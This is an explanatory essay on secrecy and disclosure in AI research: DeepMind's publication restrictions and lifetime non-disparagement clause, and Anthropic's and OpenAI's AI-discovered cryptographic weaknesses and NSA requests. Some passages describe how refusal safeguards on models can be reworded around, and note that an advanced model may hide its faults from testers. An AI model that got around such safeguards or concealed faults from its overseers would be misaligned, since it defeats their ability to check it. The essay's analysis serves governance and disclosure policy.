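At Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, the company decides whether researchers can publish their work, and it can have commercial as well as dual-use reasons to refuse. University scientists usually decide for themselves, although they may worry that holding back their work will hurt their chances of promotion. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in 2023. The combined laboratory develops the Gemini models, which compete with OpenAI's.

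### What changed in 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com, summarising the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), wrote that researchers now needed several approvals to publish and that some papers had to wait six months. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the delayed papers as "strategically sensitive" work on generative AI.

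Retellings of the report differ on the length of the delay. ZDNet Korea gives six months as the minimum, while ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives it as the maximum. This matters because only a maximum tells an author when she can expect to publish. DeepMind does not seem to have made the rules public, so almost everything outsiders know about them comes from one newspaper's sources and the company's reply.

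The scientists also described papers that DeepMind had held back. One showed that Gemini performed worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. Another analysed a security weakness in an OpenAI system, and ZDNet Korea reports that people inside DeepMind feared publishing it would look like retaliation. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions both kinds of research. Insiders told the Financial Times that papers on generative AI had become almost impossible to publish.

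Some researchers left over the changes. One called being unable to publish "a career killer", according to ITdaily. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes another who could not imagine DeepMind releasing Google's 2017 transformer paper today. The transformer is the type of neural network on which OpenAI later built its GPT models.

DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still published hundreds of papers and contributed to the main conferences. It said its security research followed a policy of "responsible disclosure", which gives the affected company a chance to act first, and that it had published some security papers under that policy. It also said it was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

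The reply does not contradict most of what the scientists said. A laboratory can publish hundreds of papers while releasing very little about its most valuable models, and it can publish some security research while blocking a paper that would embarrass a competitor. The reply does not explain why the paper on OpenAI's weakness was not published under the same policy.

### Safety, security and commerce in one review

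DeepMind's reviewers reportedly had to consider at least three kinds of harm: to the public, to the users of another company's product, and to Google's business.

The comparison with GPT-4 raised no obvious dual-use concern. Showing that one commercial model was better than another could hurt Google's reputation, but it would not help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer. Withholding unflattering results can even make safety research harder, because it leaves outsiders with a more favorable view of the model than its developers have.

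The paper on OpenAI's weakness raised a security concern because attackers might have used it. That was a reason to tell OpenAI and wait for a fix, much as Google's own Project Zero gives software makers 90 days. Most of the danger in publishing would have passed once OpenAI had fixed the weakness. Waiting would not necessarily resolve a fear of looking hostile, because the paper might look just as hostile a year later.

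A paper like the one on the transformer is harder to judge because safety and commercial reasons could both support withholding it, as with OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4. Conjecture would have kept such a method secret because it could speed up AI development, while DeepMind, according to the scientists, aimed to protect its lead.

The six-month delay also suits a commercial purpose better than a safety one. Competitors release new models several times a year, so six months is a useful lead. But delaying publication of a dangerous method does little for safety unless someone uses the time to prepare a defence, and Google can keep using the method in its own products throughout.

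Google has every right to protect its business, since it pays for the research and companies have no general duty to publish what they discover. The problem is using one review process for different reasons without telling the researcher which one applied. If she hears only "no", she can't tell whether her result is dangerous, commercially valuable or embarrassing. She needs to know because she should be careful about discussing a dangerous result even in casual conversation, but might reasonably contest a decision to withhold one that is merely embarrassing.

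Other organisations have tried to separate safety reasons for withholding research from other reasons. OpenAI's agreement with outside researchers who studied GPT-2 let the company refuse publication only on safety grounds, and Conjecture barred its staff from using its secrecy policy to hide embarrassing information. DeepMind has made no comparable public promise. It could keep a commercial review and still tell authors in writing which reason delayed a paper and when it would reconsider the decision.

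Some critics worried more about science than safety. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the restrictions marked the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would release something as important as AlphaFold, its protein structure prediction program, as readily under the new rules. AlphaFold may not be the best example, since the reported embargo targeted generative AI. But if she is right about the general effect, researchers with no part in the competition over chatbots will also lose access to useful work.

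### The rules in 2026

DeepMind does not appear to have relaxed its approach since then. In a January 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, said that commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share some work as openly, which he called "a shame" but understandable (Albergotti 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He also said it might be a good thing that AI was not advancing even faster, but he did not give safety as the reason for the secrecy.

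It is uncertain whether such secrecy slows anyone down. People at leading laboratories usually told Albergotti that it didn't, because researchers change employers so often that their companies might as well publish. Nolan's figures, from the data company Zeki, give some support to this view. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three of its main competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. An embargo on papers doesn't remove the knowledge these people take with them.

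The publication rules may have encouraged some of them to leave. Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 people in these jobs for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, but this is weak evidence that the rules caused it, since other things changed in the same period. Current and former staff told Nolan about large pay offers from competitors, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public.

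*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that a team of about 90 people responsible for AI safety and ethics would leave DeepMind in early September and join Google's department for lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. The team's work includes assessing whether Gemini could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

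Neither report describes a role for this team in approving papers. If the team has one, the people advising on whether a finding is too dangerous to publish are now in a department whose job includes protecting Google's standing with governments. Those two jobs could conflict over a paper that shows a Gemini model failing a safety test.

### A clause that lasts for life

An employee who can't publish a paper may still want to tell the public that something is wrong. In October 2026 it emerged that some DeepMind researchers in Britain had contracts that barred them for life from criticising Google.

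The most detailed account is IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on reports by the BBC and The Washington Post. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said that, in principle, her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. She gave the interview anyway, and said her colleagues were afraid of retaliation. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that she had worked at the company for three years.

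On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the same issue, posted the clause online. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. He said he had raised the matter formally inside Google in September and nothing had changed. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes another post in which he wrote that such contracts made staff afraid to speak about AI safety as well as about war.

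Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and spoke to two current employees, who asked to remain anonymous. One told the newspaper that the public often learned about the harms of AI only from the people who worked on it, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

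In response, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from its terms for new hires. The company also said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. It told reporters that it had strict policies against retaliation.

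Existing contracts did not change. Someone who joined DeepMind in 2024 may therefore still have a lifetime ban in their contract, with only the executive's assurance that Google won't enforce it. For people hired under the new terms, the ban ends when they leave. Staff want Google to delete the clause from the older contracts too. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* describes this as a demand for a clear legal guarantee.

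Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that a promise not to apply a contract term leaves the term in place. Later management could decide to apply it, and a former employee would then have to persuade a court that she had been entitled to rely on the promise. Many people would keep quiet rather than take that risk against a company as rich as Google.

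The clause did not silence everyone. In March, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic, and in July more than 1,200 people at four companies, including Google, called for a collective slowdown in AI development. But signing a letter with hundreds of other people exposes an employee less than giving a television interview, and a request for an industry-wide slowdown need not criticise Google specifically. There is also no way to count the people who read their contracts and decided to say nothing.

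### What section 43J makes void

British law already overrides part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, set out in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The rule also covers agreements other than employment contracts, including separate confidentiality agreements like Kirsch's and settlements in which a worker agrees to drop a legal claim.

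A protected disclosure must contain information, and the worker must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger listed in the Act, such as crimes, breaches of a legal obligation or threats to health or safety. The Act also limits whom the worker may tell. Workers can fairly easily get protection for a report to their employer or the appropriate regulator, but a worker who goes to a newspaper must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and will usually need to have reported it already or have good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up.

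Because of the words "in so far as", section 43J removes only the non-disparagement clause's effect on protected disclosures. The rest of the clause remains, and may or may not be enforceable for other reasons.

Suppose a researcher has test results indicating that a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and she knows that managers plan to release it without a fix. She can probably make a protected disclosure to a regulator, because the results tend to show a danger to people's safety. Section 43J probably would not help a second researcher who thinks that Google is developing AI too fast and should not work with armies, because he has a view about lawful business decisions but no particular information about wrongdoing. Much of what AI researchers want to say in public resembles the second case.

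Even the first researcher might not know her rights. By Kirsch's account, the clause had no exception for protected disclosures, so someone who read only the contract would conclude that she had to stay silent. Legally she would not have to, but she might need a lawyer to learn that. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable and told The Washington Post that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

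The Employment Rights Act 2025 will do little for these researchers. It will void any agreement that stops a worker from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, but this rule doesn't cover warnings about AI. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the rule will take effect in September 2027 and will not apply to agreements made before then.

### Methods, secrets and criticism

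DeepMind's publication review and the contract dispute involve three separate limits on what a researcher may say. People often confuse these limits, partly because companies put them in the same documents. Kirsch's ban on criticism, for instance, was part of a confidentiality agreement.

| Limit | What it prevents | Example | Can a dual-use reason support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On publishing methods | Releasing papers, code or data that would let others repeat the work | A working attack on a model that its developer has not yet fixed | Yes, for as long as the details would help someone cause harm |
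| On revealing secrets | Passing on private information in any form, including conversation | An unreleased model's test results, or the price a customer pays | Only where the secret itself is hazardous |
| On criticising the employer | Making unfavourable statements, even if they are true and already public | Liguori's objection to Google's military work | No |

A researcher can break any one of these limits without breaking the others. If she publishes the code for an attack that her employer has already described in public, she releases a method but may reveal no secret. If she tells a friend that her team did brilliant work on an unannounced model, she reveals a secret while praising the company. If she says that Google should not have signed its Pentagon agreement, which the press had covered since April, she criticises the company without revealing a secret or releasing a method.

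The most familiar argument in dual-use research is for limiting the publication of methods. It justified leaving working attacks and dangerous sequences out of papers elsewhere, and it could justify some of DeepMind's delays, but it can't justify holding back the comparison with GPT-4.

A company may have to keep an unfixed weakness secret to protect its users, and it may also want to hide its prices for the sake of profit. Contract law and trade-secret law can cover both, but only the weakness involves a dual-use reason. A company that cites safety to protect its prices makes the public less likely to believe it when it cites safety to keep a weakness secret. Even a well-founded secrecy rule may need exceptions for warnings to the public.

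A ban on criticism is a poor way to contain dangerous information because it depends on whether a statement is unfavourable. Suppose a widely used program has a flaw that attackers don't know about. An employee may lead attackers to it by complaining that managers have ignored it or by congratulating the colleagues who found it. A confidentiality rule covers both statements, but a non-disparagement clause covers only the complaint. The clause adds a ban on criticism that reveals nothing secret, but such criticism rarely creates an information hazard.

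Employers have other reasons to want such clauses. A company can lose customers over a damaging and unfair accusation, and may be unable to answer it without revealing its own secrets. Spider's Web also cautions that criticising an employer does not make an employee impartial. The employee may misjudge a risk, know only part of the story, or dislike a decision that the company was entitled to make. These arguments, which would apply to any company, support checking what critics say, and perhaps expecting some restraint from current employees. They are much weaker as arguments for a lifelong ban.

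If Google deleted the clause from its older contracts, former researchers could say in public that the company was making a mistake. Its confidentiality terms and publication review would still apply, so they would be no freer to publish an attack or describe an unreleased model.

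## The cryptography findings of 2026

Google DeepMind has not disclosed its publication rules, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has only outlined its own. In an earlier statement, Anthropic said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It decides case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases for information hazards. Anthropic does not seem to have published the procedure, so outsiders can't tell who conducts the review, what counts as difficult, or whether an author can contest the result.

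The test Anthropic described also covers only part of the problem. If a model finds a way to break an encryption system, publishing the method does little to make AI more capable, but it endangers the people who rely on the system. Anthropic faced this risk three times in the second half of 2026, after its researchers and models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it. OpenAI had made similar findings and joined the last of the three announcements.

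| | HAWK, 28 July | Lattice cryptography, 30 November | Cryptography in use, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Risk to users at the time | None, because nobody had deployed HAWK | None in practice | No immediate threat, according to the companies |
| Who heard before the public | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | A group of outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
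| What came out | The full paper and working code | Four papers with proofs | A short statement that the weaknesses exist |
| What stayed secret | Nothing essential to the attack | Some less important results, apparently | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |
| Reason given | Standards bodies invite attacks so that flaws surface before adoption | Others can test the work and use it to improve standards | An early warning gives defenders time to act |

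### HAWK, a scheme nobody used yet

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a selection process for schemes that would stay secure against quantum computers, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's encryption standards. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find an attack that halved the scheme's effective key strength. The attack cut the estimated effort needed to break the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

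Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the findings in June, roughly four to eight weeks before publication. It also asked academics whether the findings were valid and sent advance copies to the US government and companies in the industry. On 28 July it published the paper and the code, and the news went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

This was coordinated disclosure under nearly ideal conditions. The people who could act on the news were few and easy to find, and they had no users to protect. Publishing the code let other cryptographers check the attack without giving criminals anything to use it on.

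Anthropic released a second result that day, an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher. The model found the attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic had other results that it did not yet understand well enough to publish.

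A company in this position has to show its findings to specialists to learn how dangerous the findings are, and each specialist who sees a draft could reveal it. Conjecture's need-to-know rule assumed that a small group could judge its own discovery. That may not be true when a model works faster than the people checking it.

Anthropic recognised that HAWK was the easy case. It wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness in a system already in use, where an attack would have an immediate effect. It did not propose an answer, but thought one would require input from universities, government and industry, and promised an academic workshop.

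### Two weeks of private review

Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions. Hard problems about lattices underlie several cryptographic systems, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers. In November, four papers presented an unreleased Claude model's results on lattices. One describes a quantum attack that would outperform earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. The other three raised Anthropic's confidence in a related family of lattice systems.

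Anthropic shared the findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and also sent drafts to the US government. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three of the outside reviewers, who spoke to NPR before publication, considered the attack surprising in theory but completely impractical. It would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, which would take more atoms to build than the observable universe contains.

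On 30 November Anthropic published the papers, and a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment the same day. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) describes the panel as 21 researchers from universities and industry serving independently of their employers, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. The panel advises on disclosing a weakness, telling the people it affects and preparing for the next one. It found that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the current standards, and recommended that organisations continue switching to them.

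The review panel's members gave their names, and anyone could compare their conclusions with the papers. But the panel had less power than the outside reviewers in Conjecture's policy, whose agreement the company required. Anthropic chose who saw the drafts and when to publish, and the panel only assessed the results.

The secret began to leak before the two weeks were over, according to a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* by the blogger thezvi. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. Four days later the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had received a briefing on Anthropic's paper, posted a scrambled version of its title. By the next morning someone had unscrambled it.

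The panel added to the speculation by accident. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to the panel's website before the panel had explained its purpose. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some readers took it as a sign that Anthropic was about to announce something major. Weis replied that the group was independent and he had not meant to hint at anything. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds it ironic that a body created to give measured advice had added to the rumours.

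These leaks are roughly what Conjecture's arithmetic would predict, but none revealed a usable method. They created an attention hazard, because a title and a list of eminent cryptographers were enough to alarm people who could not judge the mathematics.

### Who should have calmed the public

Some researchers blamed Anthropic for the alarm. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received a draft, posted before publication that he did not think the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. The next day he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public, as The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports. Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, called the secrecy shameful and thought such a theoretical paper had never needed it.

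Knodel defended the wait and put more of the blame on commentators who speculated before the facts were out. In thezvi's view, the critics made their own mistake by assuming that because this paper was harmless in the short term, the companies were hiding nothing else.

Glazer's objection depends partly on hindsight. Anthropic had tested the attack and found that it could not threaten real systems, but outside specialists were better placed to confirm this, and they needed some time. Kobeissi's complaint is harder to answer, because once the rumours had started, Anthropic could have said in a sentence that its forthcoming paper posed no danger to systems in use.

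Any wider reassurance would have been misleading, because by then the government almost certainly knew of other weaknesses that did affect such systems. When Anthropic published the papers, it said that "the results" had no practical consequences for today's security, which was true of those four papers. But NPR reported that fears of a finding that could make modern cryptography useless had proved unfounded. Two days later, US agencies issued an urgent warning based on other discoveries. As with Conjecture's secret projects, an accurate statement about one piece of work could leave people with a false belief about the rest.

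### Weaknesses in systems people use

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The findings posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

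They said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. By December the government was helping to decide what to make public, whereas in July it had received an advance copy of a paper that Anthropic planned to publish anyway.

Government agencies also made the first public announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government networks and intercepts foreign communications, urged the operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had reported. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He too said there was no immediate danger.

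Anyone with the training could check the November results against four papers, but for the December findings the public has only statements from two companies and government agencies. The companies did not explain why they withheld the exact discovery dates. Those dates might help a rival government estimate how capable a model has to be to find the same weaknesses. But without them, outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly or how long users went without a warning.

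### Why a 90-day deadline would not work

Deadlines like Project Zero's are meant for flaws that can be patched quickly, but replacing cryptography takes much longer. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* summarises a June memo from the White House budget office that set deadlines for federal agencies. Their most important systems must have new methods of agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030 and new digital signatures by the end of 2031. Most other systems have until 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

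Even a completed switch would not make the old methods safe to reveal. Spies and criminals can copy encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it. Medical records or diplomatic messages stolen in 2026 could still be sensitive in 2040, and new encryption on the original system would not protect the stolen copies. Publication may therefore never be harmless. The plan for the protein-design data at IBBIS at least allows for declassification. OpenAI and Anthropic did not say when they would reconsider their decision, or who else could ask them to.

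Withholding the names of the algorithms harms defenders less than it might seem, because an organisation can start adopting the post-quantum standards, which are the remedy, without knowing which older system is weak. The names would still help organisations decide what to replace first, since most can't replace everything at once.

Defensive moves can also reveal information to attackers. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used standard. The announcement does not show that P-256 is one of the weak systems, but attackers can watch what well-informed companies replace first, and those companies can hardly protect their users without making visible changes.

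### The NSA's request

The government had been discussing the research with the companies for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private conversations to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

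Other accounts describe a different request. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), a summary of the same report on the political site Freedom Bunker, adds that the NSA wanted any follow-up work to stay with small teams in close contact with the agency. Heise mentions a pause in its headline but describes a request to work only through tightly defined teams that coordinated with the NSA. It says the request came before the rumours about encryption began.

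A pause would stop the discoveries, because all researchers at the companies would have to drop the subject. A need-to-know rule would let small teams continue and give a government agency access to their findings, but the teams' colleagues would lose access, including some who might have noticed a mistake.

The joint statement does not mention any request. The companies say, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they call this best practice. AFP took the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

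Both accounts could be true. The companies may have moved the work to small teams, which only some people would call a pause. Or they may have stopped looking for new attacks but kept measuring what each new model can do, although a good enough model could find a new attack during the measurement. It's also possible that at least one company never stopped. The public evidence doesn't show which is true.

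None of these reports mentions a legal order, but a request from the NSA is hard for an AI company to ignore. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

Judged as a rule for researchers, the request lacks most of the parts of a working charter. The public accounts include no definition of the work it covers, no end date and no appeal process. A researcher whose project is stopped has no published text to check the manager's explanation against. Congress could supply some oversight. Hours before the lattice papers came out, House Democrats James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. They wanted to know whether advanced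 models might break encryption and what agencies needed to protect federal networks.

### Arguments for and against slowing the research

One argument for restriction is that the research could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and notes that the companies handle their own security. Even unpublished methods can be stolen. Limiting access gives spies fewer targets, and not doing the research leaves them nothing to take. The slow move to new cryptography strengthens the argument, because any attack discovered before the switch is a risk until the switch is complete. VandeHei thinks the government's approach "seems like smart, proactive thinking".

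OpenAI and Anthropic answered by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. As they summarise her argument, slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies' own experience gives this some support, because the two competitors found weaknesses separately within what they describe as recent months, and others may be able to do the same. But both used unreleased models that few organisations could match, so we can't infer from their experience whether a less well-equipped group would need six months or five years. A five-year delay would be very valuable to organisations still replacing their systems.

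The companies' version of Goldwasser's argument supports doing the research, and they combine it with secrecy about the results. The two positions are consistent. If adversaries will eventually find the weaknesses anyway, defenders need to know about them early. Withholding the method can still give defenders some time, though this helps little unless people use it to switch away from the affected cryptography.

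Other cryptographers object that restriction would damage their field's way of deciding which systems to trust, which depends on many capable people having tried and failed to break them. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only such attacks would make anyone trust it more. Chris Peikert, another member, published an article ten days before the lattice papers asking AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

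The review group made much the same request in its assessment, asking the companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Such reports would help organisations choose replacements, but they could also reveal a successful attack that a company was keeping secret. If a company reported that nine of ten common systems had resisted its best model and left out the tenth, readers would infer that the model had broken it. To prevent this, the company would have to leave out some of its failed attacks too, or give the full list only to people it trusted.

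Some critics distrust the agency that made the request. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, predicted on the day of the joint statement that AI would inevitably find secret backdoors in encryption standards. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 had already shown that the NSA created a flawed random number generator and pushed it into a NIST standard, and NIST withdrew its recommendation the following year. In 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 for Massie's proposal to stop NIST from working with the NSA to alter standards, according to Freedom Bunker, but the final law left it out.

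Massie offered no evidence that the weaknesses of 2026 were deliberate, and the companies describe them as mathematical. His suspicion still raises a fair question about who should decide whether to disclose such weaknesses. An agency that reads foreign communications can gain from keeping a weakness secret, much as a manager at Google can gain from an unpublished method. The NSA did warn the public in this case, sooner than even the companies expected. VandeHei points out that it also has expertise no other federal agency can match. A panel like the review group would have a smaller conflict of interest, but its members would need access to the findings, and officials worried about theft would have reason to object to each additional reader.

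### Limits on the models themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic also said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards on internal models work like part of a conduct charter because they apply to systems used in the companies' own research.

Rules that bound only human researchers would not have covered much of the July work. Several copies of Claude worked together on HAWK. One dismissed the central idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the project. In the AES work, Claude ran for three days on three substantive instructions from a researcher, all urging it to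 look for something new and difficult.

Conjecture's policy depended on a researcher noticing the danger in an idea before sharing it. When AI agents do the work, they may develop an idea and pass it to one another before any person has read it. A company that wants a person to check ideas before they spread has to build that check into the system the agents run on.

The agents also leave a long written record. Claude produced about a billion tokens (fragments of text) before it had finished refining the AES attack. Conjecture told staff on secret projects to talk in person and write little down, but a language model can't work that way. Restricting access to a finding therefore means restricting access to the logs too, since anyone who reads them may be able to reconstruct the method. In July Anthropic published the part of Claude's reasoning that led to the key idea. Publishing it was harmless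 because the attack did not work on the full cipher, but a similar record of a working attack on a system in use would be among the most dangerous documents the company held.

The companies have not explained how the new safeguards work. They could train a model to refuse, have another program monitor its work, or deny it the tools it would need. Refusal alone may be weak protection, because a determined employee with permission to instruct the model can keep rewording the request. When Anthropic's researcher first asked for an attack on AES, Claude declined because it considered any improvement impossible. It tried again after the researcher told it that models tended to give up too early. Claude had not declined on safety grounds, though, and a refusal on those grounds might be harder to overcome.

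The wording of the limit is also open to dispute. Nobody was using HAWK, so a new attack on a scheme like it would seem to fall outside the rule. The weakened AES is harder to classify. No one protects data with it, but cryptographers study it partly because techniques that work on a weak version might one day extend to the full cipher. A strict safeguard would block that research and stop an engineer from testing the encryption in a bank's own software, but a loose one might let a model make most of the progress towards a real attack.

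Some people must also be able to switch the safeguards off, because a company can't learn whether a new model can break encryption without having it try. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will keep testing. The academics Peikert wants to involve would presumably need to be exempt from the safeguards too. Neither company has said who qualifies for an exemption, who grants it, or whether the NSA has a role in the decision.

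## Proposals for a code for the whole field

OpenAI and Anthropic worked out with the US government what to say about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. They had no shared rule to apply, because AI safety researchers have never agreed on one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) contains one of the most detailed proposals for a shared code, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA).

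ECAISA is mainly about when to believe a safety claim. Navaie, of Lancaster University, points out that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers often have to show that it won't. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still do something disastrous in the rest, and an advanced model may hide its faults from the people testing it. Outsiders therefore need to see the evidence, so Navaie makes openness the default and treats dual-use risk as grounds for an exception.

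Under the eight principles, researchers should publish their materials, report failures and conflicts of interest, claim no more than their evidence supports, and have someone independent check major results. They should also keep their data and code usable, invite others to attack their conclusions, and keep a record of what they don't know. Navaie first calls the eighth principle "epistemic hygiene", which includes labelling conjecture as conjecture, but in the scoring guide calls it "decision relevance" and asks authors to explain which decisions their result can support.

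Navaie intends the code to let other people reconstruct, challenge and correct a claim. Following it would not prove that a system is safe.

### Four levels of disclosure

| Level | What researchers release | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, tests, results, and data where the law allows | Anthropic's attack on HAWK |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, trained models or details of attacks, and with the reason on record | GPT-2 in February 2019 |
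| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who will repeat the work or try to break it | The protein-design data at IBBIS |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay now, and the material once the risk falls or defences exist | The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 |

Navaie draws a comparison with the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and side effects. A safety researcher could likewise publish a test's method and results without releasing the dangerous prompts.

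At all four levels, the public learns that the work exists. Conjecture's secret projects would not fit any of these levels, since the company preferred outsiders not to know how many it had. With an idea hazard, even a bare notice could tell a competitor where to look. Navaie limits this problem by asking that the public notice give only the level, the kinds of material withheld, who decided, and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no such date or condition in December.

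The ladder also covers trade secrets, which raises the same difficulty as Google DeepMind's review. To approve a restriction, a committee has to describe who could misuse the material and how. A company protecting its lead over competitors would have no convincing misuse to describe, and Navaie gives no separate procedure for commercial restrictions.

### Asking more of some claims than of others

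Navaie sorts claims into four tiers, so that someone trying out an early idea doesn't face the same paperwork as a company about to release a model:

- **T0, exploratory work:** label conjectures, list the main uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest.
- **T1, research claims:** plan the analysis in advance, report results that came to nothing, and give others what they need to repeat the work.
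- **T2, claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures:** add an independent check, a report from people who tried to break the result, a fuller account of uncertainty, and a level on the disclosure ladder.
- **T3, claims used to justify releasing a model or a decision about governing AI:** follow all eight principles, except where a committee has documented a hazard.

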